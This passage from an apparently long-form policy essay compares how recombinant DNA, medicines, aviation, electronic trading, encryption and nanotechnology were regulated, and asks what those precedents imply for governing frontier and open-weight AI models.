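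Electronic trading is the best precedent for controlling something that moves faster than officials can react. Exchanges automatically pause trading when prices move too sharply. A company that runs AI agents could set similar limits, for instance by stopping any agent that suddenly contacts hundreds of unfamiliar computers. But the exchanges had a big advantage. Because all the trades passed through them, they could cancel more than 20,000 made at absurd prices during the 2010 flash crash. If an AI agent steals a password or publishes a weapon design, nobody can undo that in the same way.

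### Encryption

Until the 1970s, governments were almost the only serious users of encryption. Then university researchers invented *public-key cryptography*, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA) feared that the technique would spread abroad and make foreign communications unreadable. According to Vermeer, the agency tried to stop public funding for the research, then used arms-export rules against it. In 1979 it held talks with academics, which led to an agreement on limited security reviews.

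The technology of strong encryption was well understood, but officials did not know how much intelligence they would lose if everyone had it, or how much commerce would come to need it. For two decades they treated it as a weapon. American companies generally could not sell it abroad unless they weakened it or kept a spare key for authorised investigators.

In the 1990s this often meant 40-bit keys, which have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer that tries a million keys per second needs almost 13 days to try them all, and one that tries a billion needs 18 minutes. As computers improved, the fixed limit on key length therefore left customers with weaker and weaker protection. A fixed compute threshold for AI also goes out of date as technology improves, but it becomes too lenient rather than too strict, letting more dangerous models through.

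By the mid-1990s, banks and online shops needed the encryption products that export controls restricted, and the 1979 agreement had collapsed. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Courts questioned whether the government could restrict the publication of software, given the constitutional protection of speech. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In 2000, the government dropped most of the export controls.

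Vermeer thinks the export controls probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But the determined users who worried the NSA most could still get it, and American software companies seem to have lost customers to foreign rivals. The controls also left a security flaw that outlasted them, because designers had built the weak export version into internet standards as an option. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still force some connections to use it.

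This is the most discouraging precedent for controlling open-weight models, which people can copy as easily as encryption software. Vermeer warns policymakers against any approach that depends heavily on stopping the spread of software or model weights. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a Substack commentary, revives the constitutional objection, arguing that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech would resemble unlawful censorship in advance.

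Before release, frontier AI differs from encryption because training a leading model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, while a student could write an encryption program on an ordinary computer. Vermeer also judges that the spread of encryption posed smaller security risks than the ones people now discuss for AI. If that is right, controls that were not justified for encryption might be justified for a few AI models, if they work.

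### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology covers materials and devices built at a scale of billionths of a metre, and companies use it in products from sunscreen to electronics. Regulators could not reliably predict which of the new particles were toxic. The materials took years to develop, which should have given legislators time to act.

In his 2021 article for the Carnegie Council, Gary Marchant recalls discussions 15 years earlier in which some participants insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. He writes that the United States still had no binding law specific to it. This is slightly overstated, since in 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to require companies to report once on certain nanoscale chemicals, though the rule did not require them to show that the materials were safe.

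The EPA had first tried a voluntary reporting programme, which it opened in January 2008. A year later, it estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanoscale materials probably on the market. That is a bad sign for voluntary disclosure in AI, although a few large AI developers are easier to watch and embarrass than hundreds of chemical companies.

The European Union went further than the United States. Since 2013 it has required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials on their packaging, and since 2020 its general chemicals law has required specific safety information about them. Officials in both places faced the same scientific uncertainty, so their different legal traditions and politics probably explain more of the contrast than the technology does.

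No disaster on the scale of thalidomide followed, but the materials may still be unsafe, because some illnesses could take decades to appear. Light regulation may have been the right choice, but nobody collected enough evidence to know.

### The six technologies compared with AI

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Medicines | Aviation | Electronic trading | Encryption | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
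| Can regulators measure the harm? | Not at first; later by experiment | Mostly, in trials | Yes, in tests and crashes | Yes, in prices | Hardly; missed intelligence leaves no trace | Poorly; illness may take decades | Partly: tests exist for hacking and some biological skills, but not for dangers nobody has named |
| Is there a physical or professional bottleneck? | Yes: laboratories and grants | Yes: factories, doctors and pharmacies | Yes for airliners; little for drones | Yes: exchanges and brokers | No | Weak: many manufacturers | Before release, because training needs many chips; hardly any once weights are public |
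| How fast do products change? | Months | Years | Decades for airliners; a year or two for drones | Weeks or less | Months for software; decades for the main methods | Years | Months, and developers also update models already in use |
| Can anyone undo a release? | Perhaps not, if organisms spread | Sales yes, injuries no | Yes, by grounding | Largely, by cancelling trades | No | Sales yes, particles in the environment no | Yes for models on a company's servers; no for open weights |
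| Can the regulator see what firms know? | Mostly; researchers published their work | Largely; firms must submit trial data | By law, but not in practice with the 737 MAX | Poorly in 2010; better now | Yes; the government often knew more | Poorly | Partly: some laws require disclosure, but the fullest access is voluntary |

The table simplifies a good deal, and some entries depend on the date. For example, Vermeer classes the genetic engineering of the Asilomar period as having no military use, but warns that this has changed. That classification was already uncertain by June 1982, when the NIH committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA to make biological weapons. Johnson reports that the committee decided an existing treaty was broad enough to cover this.

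A regulator can tolerate knowing less about a product if it can undo the release. Trading halts and aircraft groundings limited the damage from faults that regulators had missed. The scientists at Asilomar feared they might not be able to undo a mistake, so they tried to build the safeguard into the organism beforehand. The encryption controls failed largely because anyone could copy the software and the government had nothing else to control.

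The speed of change affected regulation less than one might expect. Trading firms could rewrite their programs in days, but regulators still controlled the worst effects by limiting price movements instead of regulating the programs. Nanotechnology changed slowly, yet the United States barely regulated it.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Regulation can look successful because the danger was small. The organisms discussed at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA turned out to be far less dangerous than the participants had feared, so the conference's safety rules may have prevented no harm. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces an investigation of whether Asilomar was a success, notes that people often cite it as a case where scientists identified a new technology's dangers in advance and reduced them.

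The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that a safety rule works, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks a rule is equally likely to be completely effective or completely useless, and that the danger has a 20% chance of being real. An effective rule would ensure there was no disaster, but there would be an 80% chance of none even if the rule were useless. After years without a disaster, the observer should put the chance that the rule works at 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%, only slightly above the original 50%.

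Fredrickson therefore wants people to judge Asilomar only by what its participants could have known at the time, not by the benefits or absence of harm that followed. By that standard, the pause was sensible and had few drawbacks. It is evidence that scientists can agree to be careful, but only weak evidence that such care prevents disasters.

It is also hard to tell how much regulation limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, according to Vermeer, and South Africa gave its weapons up. The gap is probably due partly to nonproliferation efforts and partly to Kennedy overestimating how many governments wanted a bomb.

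Regulatory failures can also make the speed of technology seem more important than it was, because they may result from slow politics instead. Congress failed to legislate on recombinant DNA in 1977 and on nanotechnology over a much longer period, but neither case shows that the technology was ungovernable. The 737 MAX failure had more to do with delegation and concealment than with novelty.

Six cases are also far too few to estimate a rate of success. If four of them count as successes, which is debatable, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 22% to 96%, even if the six were a random sample of all regulated technologies. They aren't a random sample, because they are famous for causing alarm or leading to a notable rule. Technologies that frightened nobody are missing, as are those whose harms drew so little notice that nobody made rules for them.

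### Other people's comparisons

Researchers who compare AI with earlier technologies have the same trouble choosing which ones to study. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. That choice is reasonable for testing those proposals, but it leaves out ordinary product regulation. Comparisons with medicines and aviation fill part of that gap but leave out nuclear technology and the internet.

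The history of nuclear technology strengthens the case for regulating physical bottlenecks. Governments could monitor enriched uranium, weapons tests and missiles much more easily than scientific knowledge, which spread anyway. Vermeer thinks international arrangements like those for nuclear technology might suit AI if it proves very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track. The internet's history supports lighter regulation. The US government paid for the internet's early development, then left private groups to set its standards. But the early internet posed no obvious threat to human safety, so its success is a poor guide to governing AI models that could help people build weapons.

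*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The lessons concern four subjects: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international agreements, and domestic safety rules. A lesson may apply to AI in one of these areas but not in another because, for instance, nuclear treaties depend on uranium and the practice of inspecting reactors does not.

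Historians add that governments often settle for less than the best design. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the nonproliferation system consists of measures that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones available. Similarly, the NIH guidelines left out private companies because Congress could not agree on a law.

The choice of precedent also depends on which part of the AI industry someone wants to regulate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws lessons from the FDA for regulating foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* finds that the FDA's approach fits those products better than the models themselves. Testers can check whether a medical program detects a disease, but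 they cannot list in advance every harm that a general-purpose model might do. For general-purpose models, the paper suggests looking at financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

The flash crash gives this suggestion some support, since the danger came from programs interacting rather than from any single program. But financial regulators can see and stop most activity in their markets. The AI Now Institute's objection to drug-style testing is also weaker for the few severe dangers that people can already name. A regulator might use tests like the FDA's to check whether an AI system could help someone make biological weapons, and limits like those on exchanges to govern how agents behave.

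The comparative studies agree most clearly about institutions. In its lessons for British AI policy, the Ada Lovelace Institute calls for independent regulators with enough money and legal authority to act over the long term. The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator has authority but relies too much on the company for expertise. Self-regulation looks like a poor substitute. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that somewhat resembled AI, including Asilomar. Self-governance seemed more likely where the risk was obvious, the field was small and the government looked ready to step in. Frontier AI has few leading developers, and governments are now threatening to act, but the developers compete much more intensely than the biologists of 1974 did.

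### What has a precedent and what does not

Each of the main difficulties in governing AI has come up before with other technologies. In the 1970s, biologists could not predict what their genetically engineered organisms would do. Trading programs acted faster than officials could follow, and people copied encryption software in ways no government could control. Boeing knew things about its aircraft that the FAA did not.

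In each of those cases, something else made the problem easier. Recombinant DNA might have spread irreversibly, but a small number of laboratories did the work, published their results and depended on public money. Nobody could recall encryption software, but everyone knew what it did, and new versions did not bring unexpected abilities. Exchanges could stop trading, and airlines could ground their aircraft.

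The release of a frontier model's weights combines five conditions that do not all occur together in any of the six. Nobody has a complete list of what the model can do, and users may extend its abilities after they download it. The developer holds most of the evidence, nobody can recall the copies, and a more capable model may follow within months. Regulators have dealt with two or three of these conditions at once.

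A model that stays on its developer's servers poses a more familiar problem. The developer can withdraw it, as airlines withdrew the 737 MAX, and can set automatic limits on it, as exchanges do on trading. A government would still need to know what the developer knows about the model, and to check again whenever it changed substantially. These inspections would be more frequent than those for medicines or airliners, but of a kind regulators already understand.

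Other technologies offer less precedent for governing a powerful model that a company uses internally before release. Regulators of medicines and aircraft supervise some trials and test flights, but they mainly decide what may go on sale. The NIH guidelines are the closest match among the six, because they governed research and required stronger containment for experiments whose results were harder to predict. They applied to laboratories that wanted government money, but a government would need a law to impose similar rules on AI companies.
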